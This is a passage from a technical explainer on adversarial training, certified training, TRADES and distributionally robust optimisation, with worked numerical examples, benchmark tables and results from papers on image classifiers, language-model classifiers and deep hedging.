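δ can be treated as fixed because it is already at a maximum of the loss. A small shift in δ either leaves the loss almost unchanged or would have to cross the limit ε to raise it. In the linear example, the worst change stays at (−0.3, +0.3) until one of the weights changes sign, so treating it as fixed introduces no error.

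Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly. Setting negative values to zero puts kinks in the loss, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues used the gradient anyway and found that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

The argument fails if the search for the worst change is poor. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network on images changed by a single large step, it fitted the narrow set of images that this attack produces and had no robustness against PGD.

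### Attacks overestimate robust accuracy

The choice of attack matters just as much when measuring a finished model. Mądry and colleagues reported these results for one adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, always with a limit of 8:

| Search for the worst change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original images) | 87.3% |
| One step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

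The network is the same in every row, and only the search differs. Any harmful change an attack finds is real, but it may miss others, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. On handwritten digits, the adversarially trained network was 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack tried. The accuracy of an ordinarily trained network of the same design fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under a single-step attack.

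The size of the network also mattered. Some small networks that could learn to classify digits with ordinary training gave every image the same class when trained against PGD. Mądry and colleagues explain that separating whole neighbourhoods of images requires a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves.

### Certified training

Certified training computes an upper bound on the loss over every change in the perturbation set, rather than searching for the worst one, and adjusts the parameters to lower that bound. If the bound for an input is low enough, no allowed change can make the model give a wrong answer.

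An example network has one input x, between −0.5 and 0.5, and two hidden neurons, max(0, x + 1) and max(0, x). Its margin is the first neuron's value minus the second's. The smallest margin is 0.5, at x = −0.5, where the logistic loss is 0.47.

A gradient search that starts at x = 0.3 doesn't move, because both neurons rise at the same rate there and the slope is zero. It returns a loss of 0.31, which is lower than the true worst case. Bounding the neurons separately gives ranges of 0.5 to 1.5 and 0 to 0.5, so the margin could be as low as 0 and the loss as high as 0.69. This is a safe upper bound, but it is higher than the true worst case. Adversarial training would lower the search's estimate of 0.31, and certified training with these ranges would lower the upper bound of 0.69.

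One of the best-known methods, published by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter in 2018, uses tighter bounds. When a neuron could be positive or negative, the method bounds its possible values with straight lines that depend on the input. In this example, the lines give a smallest margin of exactly 0.5. The bounds become looser in deeper networks, as they do in differential verification, and training may reduce accuracy to make the network easier to bound.

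Huang and colleagues write that certified defences are often slow or withstand attacks less well than adversarially trained models. Adversarial training therefore tends to give higher accuracy under attack, but unlike a certified defence, it gives no proof that a better attack won't reduce that accuracy.

### TRADES

Many current recipes use a different objective called TRADES, which separates accuracy from stability. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, write it in this general form:

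choose θ to minimise the average of [ φ(f(x), y) + (1/t) × max over x′ of φ(f(x′), f(x)) ]

Here x′ is any permitted changed version of x, and φ measures the gap between two values. The accuracy term, φ(f(x), y), compares the model's output on x with the label y. The stability term compares the model's outputs on x and x′. A smaller t puts more weight on stability.

In the linear example, the probability of class +1 is 0.818 at the original input and 0.646 after the worst change. If φ is the squared difference, the accuracy term is (1 − 0.818)² = 0.033 and the largest stability gap is (0.818 − 0.646)² = 0.030. The total is 0.063 at t = 1 and 0.181 at t = 0.2.

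The stability term is a small deviation maximisation that uses the model's own output at x as the reference, where other methods use a separate model. It needs no label, so it also works on unlabelled inputs. But it penalises changes to wrong answers as well as right ones. If the correct label in the example were −1, the term would still penalise the drop from 0.818 to 0.646, although that drop moves the output towards the correct answer. Only the accuracy term would push the model to correct its mistake.

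Peng and Yang prove that TRADES stays close to the usual worst-case objective when a model predicts numbers instead of classes. With squared loss and t = 1, the TRADES objective minus the unavoidable label noise is between 0.5 and 5 times the worst-case squared error.

### The best current results

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table gives RobustBench's leading CIFAR results and the top ImageNet result from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 models from the leaderboard.

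| Dataset | Largest change per colour value | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The ImageNet figure may be slightly too high, because it comes from a model that uses MeanSparse, an operation added to a network after training. A MeanSparse model also scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to the operation reduced this to 73.10%. Such gaps can arise from gradient masking, where a model's gradients mislead an attack without making the model more robust. *Auto-ART* (2026) notes that researchers have also found gradient masking in TRADES models trained with some settings.

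Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 since Mądry's 45.8% has come from more training images. Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images falls while the training loss keeps improving. Training on images generated by diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, reduces this problem. In results that Huang and colleagues collected, one network design reached 63.35% with a million generated images and 67.31% with 20 million and longer training. The leading CIFAR-10 model used 300 million generated images.

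Huang and colleagues also made the classifier's internal representation of each attacked image resemble a diffusion model's representation of the original. Their best CIFAR-10 model reached 72.03% robust accuracy and 95.13% ordinary accuracy. The leader has higher robust accuracy but lower ordinary accuracy.

### The cost in computation

An update that uses ten PGD steps requires about eleven gradient calculations, ten to search for the worst input change and one to update the parameters, while ordinary training requires one. Researchers have therefore tried to use a single search step. The main risk is catastrophic overfitting, in which the model still resists the one-step attack but suddenly loses almost all its robustness to stronger ones.

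*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares one-step and ten-step training on CIFAR-100. For the smallest changes tested, a one-step method called N-FGSM reached 22.68% robust accuracy, close to ten-step training's 23.78%. For the largest changes, N-FGSM's robust accuracy fell to zero, while ten-step training kept 4.13%.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a later paper, comes closer to solving the problem. It describes a fast method that collapsed in about half of its runs on CIFAR-10. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and average robust accuracy was 50.45%. In the paper's comparison, only a multi-step method did better, and it took several times as much computation. Four runs are too few to show that collapses have become rare.

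### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust models usually make more mistakes on unaltered inputs. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Papers on robustness rarely report this comparison, so Bunzel assembled it for the models on RobustBench. The table gives the average drop in accuracy on unaltered inputs, in percentage points. In the "Euclidean" row, the limit is on the overall length of the change instead of the change to each colour value.

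| Benchmark | All robust models, against the same design with ordinary training | Ten most robust models, against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 8.5 | 13.1 |

The middle column isolates the effect of robust training better, but it covers only models for which Bunzel found an exact match, including weak ones from as early as 2018. The right-hand column is closer to the choice facing someone who wants the best available model, though part of the gap it shows comes from differences in design.

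Whether the loss of ordinary accuracy is unavoidable depends partly on the data. In the lender example, it was unavoidable because two close cases had opposite labels. Bunzel cites theoretical work arguing that the trade-off is inherent and not just a result of poor training. The balance can also be a deliberate choice. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) varied a trade-off setting in his own training method on CIFAR-10. As he increased it, two network designs gained robust accuracy and lost ordinary accuracy.

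But current models have not reached any such limit. On ImageNet, aligning one network with a diffusion model raised its ordinary accuracy from 74.40% to 76.30% and its robust accuracy from 54.34% to 56.42%. Peng and Yang also find that when the quantity to be predicted varies smoothly with the input, the best achievable worst-case error shrinks with more data at the same rate as the ordinary error, as long as the changes to the input stay below a critical size. That critical size shrinks as the amount of data grows.

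For photographs, a change of 8/255 almost never turns one object into another, so conflicting labels probably explain little of the loss. Too little data and imperfect training are more likely causes.

### Weak protection outside the perturbation set

A model trained against one set of changes may fail against others. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier withstood changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the limit used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that. Some limit is inevitable because, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 per pixel can turn any picture into the same uniform grey.

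A model's robust accuracy on the kind of change it was trained against doesn't reliably predict its robust accuracy on other kinds. Huang and colleagues trained two ImageNet networks against changes of up to 4/255 to each input value, and both had about 56% robust accuracy on such changes. They also tested the networks on changes with a Euclidean length of up to 2, which can alter a few pixels heavily. On these, one network scored 55.81% and the other 47.64%.

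*Auto-ART* describes a broader test, MultiRobustBench, which ran nine attacks at 20 strengths against 16 models. In the worst case across attacks, the models did worse than random guessing. A result like this depends heavily on the strongest attacks included, since a strong enough attack defeats any classifier.

Models can also differ from human judgement in ways that don't involve small changes to an input. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched for disagreements between four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers. For each pair, they adjusted the inputs of an image generator until the two classifiers confidently gave the image different labels, such as lion and race car. They then showed 60 people images from a set of 1,008 and asked them to choose between the two classes for each image.

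The classifiers matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched those choices at least 85% of the time. The classifiers' average was almost certain to be 50%, because each image was made for a pair of classifiers so that one would agree with any given answer and the other would not. But none of the four classifiers was consistently closer to people than the others.

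A fairer comparison was with 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. These classifiers agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust training still left a substantial gap between models and people on images that people found fairly easy to classify.

### Tolerating a small share of harmful changes

Critics of adversarial training object that it lowers ordinary accuracy to guard against changes that would almost never happen by chance. One reply is probabilistic robustness, which requires a model to withstand most of the possible changes to each input, such as 99% of them, instead of all of them. A chapter in Robey's thesis on balancing average and worst-case performance covers this approach. SimCert makes a similar relaxation when comparing two networks.

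In the two-feature example, suppose each feature shifts by a random amount between −0.3 and 0.3. The worst-case margin is 0.6, and 99% of the changes leave a margin of at least 0.72, so ignoring the worst 1% makes little difference.

When an input has many features, the worst change reduces the margin far more than a random change typically does. In a linear classifier with 3,072 features whose weights all have the same absolute size, random shifts partly cancel out, so the worst drop in the margin is 96 times the standard deviation of the drop from a random change. The margin needed to withstand 99% of random changes is therefore only about 2.4% of the margin needed to withstand every change.

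This supports the objection when changes come from sensor noise or rounding, because requiring the full margin would then reduce accuracy for protection that is rarely needed. It also shows why probabilistic robustness can't replace adversarial training against an attacker, who can deliberately search for the remaining 1%.

### Language models

Tokens are discrete, so text cannot be changed by a small amount in the way that a pixel can be made slightly brighter. The perturbation set for text therefore usually consists of tokens that an attacker may add or replace, and finding the worst change means searching over these separate options.

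*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much computation adversarial training needs as language models grow. It tested classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes, on tasks such as recognising spam and judging film reviews. In each round, an automated attack searched for text that would make the classifier answer wrongly, and the classifier then trained on that text. The attack became stronger over the rounds. The smallest model had 60 rounds and the largest had five, to keep total computation similar.

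Training counted as successful once a strong attack worked no more than 10% of the time at two consecutive checks. Accuracy on unattacked text also had to stay within two points of its starting value.

The computation needed to reach the target grew more slowly than model size. The estimated exponent was 0.35 for film reviews and 0.40 for a password-matching task, so a model ten times larger needed about 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation. These estimates are rough, and the exponent for film reviews ranged from 0.15 to 0.54.

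The strength of the training attack also mattered here. In the spam experiment, models of every size missed the target when trained against a weaker attack that tried random tokens.

The favourable trend for classifiers may not carry over to chatbots. The classifiers only had to choose between fixed labels, so a wrong answer was easy to define. A chatbot can fail in many more ways, and training it against attacks also requires a judge to decide which answers are harmful.

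## How is a model trained against the worst group or distribution?

Adversarial training guards against small changes to individual inputs. It does little for a model that works well on most of its data but badly on one kind of case, because that model fails on unaltered inputs. These failures become more frequent as such cases become more common, for example when a lender whose model was trained mostly on salaried applicants starts to receive applications from self-employed people.

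Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) takes the worst case over whole data distributions:

choose θ to minimise [ max over Q in U of the average of L(θ, x, y) for examples (x, y) drawn from Q ]

Here U is the uncertainty set, which some papers call an ambiguity set. We can picture the maximum as an opponent who picks the distribution in U on which the current model has the highest average loss. If U contains only the distribution of the training data, DRO is the same as ordinary training.

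### Three kinds of uncertainty set

The simplest uncertainty set contains every mixture of some known groups. The average loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so no mixture can have a higher loss than the worst single group. The opponent therefore puts all the weight on that group:

worst-case loss = max over groups g of the average loss in group g

Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.1 on group A, which contains 95% of the examples, and 1.0 on group B, which contains the other 5%. Its average loss over all the data is 0.145, but its worst-group loss is 1.0. A second model with losses of 0.2 on A and 0.4 on B has a higher average loss, 0.21, but a lower worst-group loss, 0.4. The first model is better by the average loss, which ordinary training minimises, and the second is better by the worst-group loss, which DRO over groups minimises.

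If the groups are unknown, U can contain every distribution within a fixed divergence of the observed one. A divergence measures how much the shares of the examples have changed. A common choice is the KL divergence, which is the sum of q ln(q/p) over all examples, where p is an example's observed share and q is its new share.

Suppose each example above has exactly its group's average loss. If the KL divergence is limited to 0.1, the opponent can raise group B's share from 5% to about 17%, which raises the average loss from 0.145 to 0.26. Raising group B's share to 100% would require a limit of ln 20, or about 3.0.

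A divergence set lets the opponent reweight the examples but not create new ones, because the divergence becomes infinite if Q gives probability to an input absent from the observed data. Birrell and Shen (2026) note in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* that such sets therefore cannot represent the altered inputs that adversarial training must handle.

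A transport distance does allow new inputs, because it measures how far the data would have to move to turn one distribution into another. The Wasserstein distance of order p pairs the inputs of the two distributions in the cheapest possible way and calculates

(average of distance^p over all pairs)^(1/p)

### How moving a distribution relates to changing single inputs

With p = 1, the limit applies to the average distance moved. If there are 100 inputs and the limit is 0.01, the opponent can move every input by 0.01, or move one input by 1 and leave the others alone. As p grows, long moves count more heavily, and at p = ∞ only the longest one counts. Every input can then move by up to the limit, as in the usual form of adversarial training. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* also contrasts a uniform bound on every input's change with attacks on the distribution.

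For values of p between these extremes, the opponent must choose how to divide its budget among the inputs. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) gives a formula for this that becomes accurate as the radius δ of the uncertainty set shrinks. For p = 2, the opponent should move each input a distance proportional to its slope, which is the most its loss can rise per unit of distance.

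For two inputs with slopes of 3 and 1, the formula gives moves of 1.34δ and 0.45δ, which raise the average loss by about 2.24δ. An attack on single inputs would move both by δ and raise the average loss by 2δ.

Birrell and Shen use an equivalent formulation in which the opponent pays for each move. For every example z, the opponent looks for the new example z′ that maximises

L(θ, z′) − λ × (cost of moving z to z′)

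where the price λ depends on how much movement U allows. This reduces a search over all distributions to a search around each example plus the choice of one number. If moves of up to ε are free, and longer moves and changes of label cost infinitely much, the result is the inner maximisation of ordinary adversarial training.

Other transport costs penalise moving an input beyond ε instead of forbidding it, so the opponent does so only when an especially damaging input lies just outside. Transport can also be combined with a divergence, so that the opponent moves the inputs and then gives more weight to the most damaging ones. Birrell and Shen report that both changes improved robustness in earlier experiments.

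### The group DRO algorithm

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced a widely used algorithm for known groups. It keeps a weight for each group and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a group at random and an example from it, and calculate the loss.
2. Multiply that group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
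3. Adjust θ to lower the loss on the example, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

In the example with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, suppose both groups start with a weight of 0.5 and η is 1. Updating both groups at once, for simplicity, multiplies their weights by e^0.1 = 1.105 and e^1 = 2.718. After rescaling to sum to 1, the weights are 0.29 and 0.71. Group B now has 71% of the influence on the next change to θ, compared with 5% in ordinary training.

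If the losses didn't change, group B's weight would reach 99% after five updates. Normally group B's loss falls as the model learns from that group, and the weights stop shifting once the two groups' losses are equal.

Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which switched to whichever group had the highest average loss at each step, was sometimes unstable. Group DRO instead changes the group weights gradually, which also allowed them to prove that it approaches the best worst-group loss, with an error that shrinks like 1/√T after T steps. The proof requires the loss to be convex in θ, which it is not for neural networks. Group DRO takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training, so it is much faster than adversarial training with a ten-step search.

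A simpler alternative is to give small groups a larger, fixed weight. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, some fixed weighting of the data leads to the DRO solution, but finding that weighting requires solving the DRO problem. When the loss is not convex, there may be no such weighting. In their two-example counterexample, DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0.

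### Worst-group results from 2019

Sagawa and colleagues tested the algorithm on three tasks in which a misleading clue usually predicts the label:

- **Waterbirds:** The model classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds. In the training images, 95% of each type appear on the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land.
- **CelebA:** The model classifies celebrities' hair as blond or dark. Only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men.
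- **MultiNLI:** The model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, so a model may rely on them.

The groups are the combinations of label and clue. The table gives accuracy on new data for the group where each model did worst.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, run to a near-perfect fit | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
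| Group DRO, run to a near-perfect fit | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

When a model fits its training data almost perfectly, every group's training loss is close to zero, so the weights have little difference between groups to correct. The models had memorised the small groups without learning anything that carried over to new examples. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO does not improve results in this situation, although it gained 17 points on Waterbirds.

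Group DRO needed strong regularisation, meaning anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data exactly. Stopping training early is one form, and a heavy penalty on large parameters had a similar effect on the two image tasks. A regularised model cannot fit every example, so the training method affects which groups it fits well. Ordinary training fitted the larger groups at the expense of the small ones, which group DRO prevented.

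Comparing the last two rows exaggerates the benefit, because stopping early made ordinary training much worse on the image tasks. Sagawa and colleagues also compared the methods after tuning each one for worst-group accuracy:

| Task | Ordinary | Fixed weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

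Giving every group the same fixed weight achieved most of the gain on the image tasks but failed on MultiNLI. Group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than ordinary training's.

Part of the gain on Waterbirds came from an adjustment for group size. For small groups, models tend to do worse on new data than on training data, so the adjusted method adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples. With C = 1, this adds 0.1 for a group of 100 and 0.01 for a group of 10,000. In a separate test, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. When C was set too high, the model did better on the small groups but worse on the large ones.

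### Work from 2025 and 2026

In *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025) object that the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues updates θ with a plain gradient step, while the most successful optimisers for neural networks, such as Adam, adapt the step size for each parameter. Their method, ALSO, combines an Adam-style step with group weights, and they prove that it converges for non-convex losses.

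The ALSO method also subtracts a penalty, λ times the KL divergence between the current weights and a chosen set of starting weights, to keep all the weight from going to one group. If two groups had average losses of 0.1 and 1.0, with equal starting weights and λ = 1, their weights would settle at 0.29 and 0.71 instead of moving towards 0 and 1.

Feoktistov and colleagues report better results than ordinary optimisers and earlier DRO methods on tasks that include unbalanced data and defence against attacks. But their objective uses each group's total loss, scaled so that equal weights reproduce ordinary training, rather than the worst-group loss. For the groups of 95% and 5%, the scaled totals are 0.19 and 0.10, so the weights would shift towards the larger group. Protecting the smaller group would require different starting weights or sampling both groups equally often, and the method allows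 either.

For sets of distributions defined by a transport distance, *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) extends TRADES from attacks on single inputs to attacks on the data distribution. The method fine-tunes a trained network instead of training one from scratch.

Birrell and Shen prove that the lowest achievable worst-case loss on a sample of n examples is, with high probability, close to its value on the population. The guarantee covers transport sets and, for classification, sets that combine transport with a divergence. It includes a term for the complexity of the model family, and this term shrinks with more data only under certain conditions.

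Researchers have also applied DRO to the pretraining, fine-tuning, pruning and alignment of language models, according to work cited in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025).

### Hedging against a shifted market

The deep-hedging experiment by He and colleagues shows a possible drawback of protecting a model against a shifted distribution. A bank that has sold an option, a contract whose payout depends on a future price, can reduce its risk by trading the underlying asset. Deep hedging trains a neural network to decide how much of the asset to hold at each date. The network learns from simulated price paths, so it may perform badly if the real market behaves differently.

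In the main experiments, the paths came from the Heston model, in which a price's volatility also varies at random. The loss measured how much the bank loses in the worst outcomes. It needs no labels, because the price path and the bank's trades determine the result. The opponent could change the paths within a Wasserstein distance δ. For δ below 0.1, the changes were hard to detect with standard statistics. For example, the correlation between prices at different dates changed by less than 0.005.

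The table gives the loss of a strategy trained against shifts of δ = 0.1 when the researchers attacked it with shifts of various sizes.

| Size of shift | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the robust strategy | 1.980 | 2.004 | 2.053 | 2.106 | 2.255 | 3.116 | 4.316 |

The robust strategy had a higher loss than an ordinary strategy trained on the same 100,000 paths when there was little or no shift, and a substantially lower loss when the shift was large. At a shift of 0.03, both had a loss of 2.053. A third strategy, trained against shifts of only 0.01, had a loss of 2.030 at the same shift. Training against large shifts is therefore a poor choice if only small ones occur.

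When data were scarce, robust training helped even without a distribution shift. With 5,000 training paths, the average loss on a million new paths from the same model was 2.86 for robust strategies and 6.21 for ordinary ones. With 100,000 paths, both were about 1.95. A small sample can differ considerably from the distribution it came from, and robust training protects against that difference too. Robust training took about ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

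The evidence from real markets is more limited. He et al. tested strategies on the share prices of five large companies from 9 March 2020, when markets were under severe stress. Adversarial training improved the results for all five when the simulation used one fixed set of market parameters. When the simulation already varied the parameters, adversarial training improved three results and made two slightly worse. Each result comes from a single price path, so luck could account for some of the differences.

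### Choosing the uncertainty set

Critics often object that DRO's guarantee depends on a set of distributions that somebody has to choose in advance. A set that is too small may leave out the shift that actually happens, while one that is too large trains the model for implausible data and makes it worse on ordinary data. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to the radius of this set.

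One response is to choose the radius using separate validation data. In the hedging experiment, the best radius for attacks on prices alone fell from 0.3 with 5,000 paths to 0.01 with 100,000. But the validation paths came from the same simulation as the training paths, so this procedure measures how much protection a small sample needs, not how far a future market might move. Reassuringly, the results followed a similar pattern on paths simulated with market parameters up to 10% higher or lower.

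Sagawa and colleagues instead use prior knowledge to define the groups. This allows large shifts, since a group can grow from 1% of the data to all of it, but only in directions that someone considers plausible. The groups do not have to be exact. In one CelebA test, they replaced the attribute "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

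This still requires someone to suspect the right kind of problem and label the training examples accordingly. *Just Train Twice* avoids labelling the training data by group. It trains one model, then a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Those examples may belong to a neglected group, but they may also be mislabelled.

### Noisy groups and outliers

A group's loss can be high because the model has learned the group poorly or because its labels are unpredictable, and DRO does not distinguish between the two. If the labels in one group are effectively coin tosses, no model can achieve an average logistic loss below ln 2, or 0.69, on new examples from that group. The loss in another group could then be anything up to 0.69 without affecting the worst-group loss. One remedy is to subtract each group's unavoidable loss, as in methods based on excess loss or regret.

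Single outliers cause a similar problem, especially when the opponent can choose any small share of the data. Suppose 99 training examples each have a loss of 0.1 and one mislabelled example has a loss of 10. The mislabelled example accounts for about half of the ordinary average loss. If the opponent can select any 5% of the data, that example accounts for 96% of the loss that training tries to reduce. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas note that several divergence-based sets tend to give extreme examples more weight in this way.

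Averaging the loss over each known group dilutes an outlier, but not by much if the group is small. Among the 56 images of waterbirds on land, one image with a loss of 10 would add 0.18 to the group's average. Limiting how far the group weights can move, as the penalty in ALSO does, reduces the damage from a noisy group but also weakens the protection for a group that really does need more weight.

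Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas propose treating corrupted training data and distribution shift as separate problems. They assume that an adversary has replaced a share ε of the training examples with arbitrary ones, and that the clean distribution may also shift before the model is used. Some earlier methods enlarge the uncertainty set to cover the bad examples, without distinguishing corruption in the training data from later changes in the distribution.

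The method applies to models that depend on a weighted sum of the features and have a convex loss whose slope is bounded. For these models, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) with a Wasserstein distance of order 1 is equivalent to minimising the ordinary loss plus a penalty on large weights. At each step, the algorithm estimates a particular average of the features, using a technique from robust statistics that limits the influence of corrupted examples. The error in the final objective is at most proportional to √ε, where ε is the fraction of corrupted examples, so reducing that fraction to a quarter halves the bound. This guarantee does not cover neural networks, for which the equivalence does not hold.

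### Loss and classification error

Training usually minimises a smooth loss as a substitute for the number of errors, and the group with the highest average loss may not have the highest error rate. Suppose a model gets nine of ten examples right in one group, with a loss of 0.05 each, and one confidently wrong, with a loss of 5. The group's average loss is 0.545 and its error rate is 10%. In another group, the model gets six of ten right, with a loss of 0.2 each, and four narrowly wrong, with a loss of 0.8 each. That group's average loss is 0.44, but its error rate is 40%. Group DRO would shift weight towards the first group because its average loss is higher.

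If the uncertainty set is a divergence ball, training on the error count itself would not help, because the classifier with the fewest ordinary errors is also the best in the worst case. Each example would have a loss of 0 or 1, so the opponent could only shift weight from correct answers to wrong ones. The worst-case error rate therefore depends only on the ordinary rate and rises with it. With a KL limit of 0.1, for example, an ordinary error rate of 5% becomes 17% in the worst case, and 10% becomes 26%. If DRO with such a set produces a different classifier from ordinary training, the difference comes from the loss used in place of the error count.

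Known groups avoid this second problem, because two classifiers with the same overall error rate can have very different error rates in their worst groups. To address the mismatch between loss and error, Sagawa and colleagues trained with the smooth loss but chose the stopping point and other settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. This requires enough validation examples in every group, since one extra mistake in a group of ten changes its accuracy by ten percentage points. They had made the Waterbirds images themselves, so they could put equal numbers of each bird type on land and water in the validation set. They warn that choosing settings would be noisier with a validation set as unbalanced as the training data.

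## Does small disagreement imply low worst-case loss, or the reverse?

Small disagreement and low worst-case loss do not imply each other in general. A single-step attack cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' ordinarily trained digit classifier to 6.4%. An exact copy of that classifier has a maximum deviation of zero from it on any certification set, but the same attack also cuts the copy's accuracy to 6.4%.

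A model can have low worst-case loss and still disagree strongly with a reference model. Suppose the reference model gives every loan applicant a 0.95 probability of approval. A new model gives 0.03 to the applicants the lender should refuse, and that output barely changes under any allowed change to their records. The new model's worst-case loss on these applicants is therefore low, even though its output differs from the reference model's by 0.92.

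With some added conditions, however, each property does limit the other.

### Carrying a loss limit from one model to another

Suppose that changing a model's output by one unit changes the loss by at most λ, whatever the label. If D is the absolute difference between two outputs, then at any input x′

loss of f at x′ ≤ loss of f0 at x′ + λ × D(f(x′), f0(x′))

Taking the worst allowed change to each example gives

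worst-case loss of f ≤ worst-case loss of f0 + λ × maximum deviation

provided that the certification set contains every allowed change to every example. The inequality holds for each example separately, so it also holds for the average that robust training minimises.

For the logistic loss and outputs measured in log-odds, λ is 1, because the slope of this loss is always between −1 and 0. If the reference has a worst-case loss of 0.4 and the two models' log-odds never differ by more than 0.3, the new model's worst-case loss is at most 0.7.

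A closer calculation gives a tighter upper limit on the loss. On a single example, a loss of 0.4 corresponds to a margin of 0.71. A deviation of 0.3 can reduce the margin only as far as 0.41, where the loss is 0.51. A model that is exactly undecided has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, so a limit of 0.51 guarantees that the new model classifies the example correctly, which a limit of 0.7 does not.

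The result depends on how the outputs are measured. The logistic loss is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. If p falls from 0.11 to 0.01, the deviation is 0.1, but the loss rises from 2.2 to 4.6. The slope grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no single λ works for every input. A cap on the deviation in probabilities therefore limits the logistic loss only where the reference's p is larger than the cap. Squared error, (p − y)², avoids this problem because its slope never exceeds 2.

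The condition on the certification set is easy to violate. Two models can agree on every recorded input but differ on inputs a short distance away. If each feature of an input may change by up to ε, the set must extend at least that far around every example. The inequality also needs a proved upper bound on the maximum deviation, not just the largest deviation found by a search.

### When a lead is large enough to survive the difference

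Classification error jumps from 0 to 1 when the predicted class changes, so it has no λ. A limit on the deviation can still guarantee that two models choose the same class if the reference's top class leads the others by a large enough margin.

Suppose that no class score differs by more than τ between a reference model and a second model. The reference's top class can score at most τ lower in the second model, and any other class at most τ higher, so the lead shrinks by at most 2τ. Both models therefore predict the same class wherever the reference's lead is greater than 2τ. If the reference scores class A at 5.0 and class B at 3.5, the lead is 1.5. With τ = 0.7, the second model might score them at 4.3 and 4.2, so A still scores higher. With τ = 0.8, the scores might be 4.2 and 4.3, so B scores higher.

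*CC-Cert* (2021) proves the same rule for a single classifier when its input changes. The predicted class stays the same if every output moves by less than half the gap between the top two outputs. The same arithmetic applies when the two sets of scores come from different models.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, use this margin to transfer robustness certificates from a pruned network to the original. Their verifier is designed for Ising machines, special hardware that searches for the best setting of many on-off variables. These machines have room for only a limited number of variables, and a pruned network needs fewer of them. The method has three steps:

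1. Find a τ such that no class score differs by more than τ between the two networks, for any allowed change to the input.
2. Calculate lower and upper bounds on the pruned network's worst-case margin, which is the smallest lead of the correct class over all allowed changes.
3. If the lower bound is above 2τ, the original network is certified robust on that example. If the upper bound is −2τ or less, the original is not robust there. Otherwise the result is undetermined.

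With τ = 0.2, if the pruned network's worst-case margin on an example is at least 0.5, the original network's is at least 0.1. If such bounds show that the original is robust on 70 of 100 examples and not robust on 20, with 10 undecided, its robust accuracy is between 70% and 80%.

The reference here is the pruned network, although a developer would more often use the original. The transfer works in either direction because the limit on the difference is symmetric.

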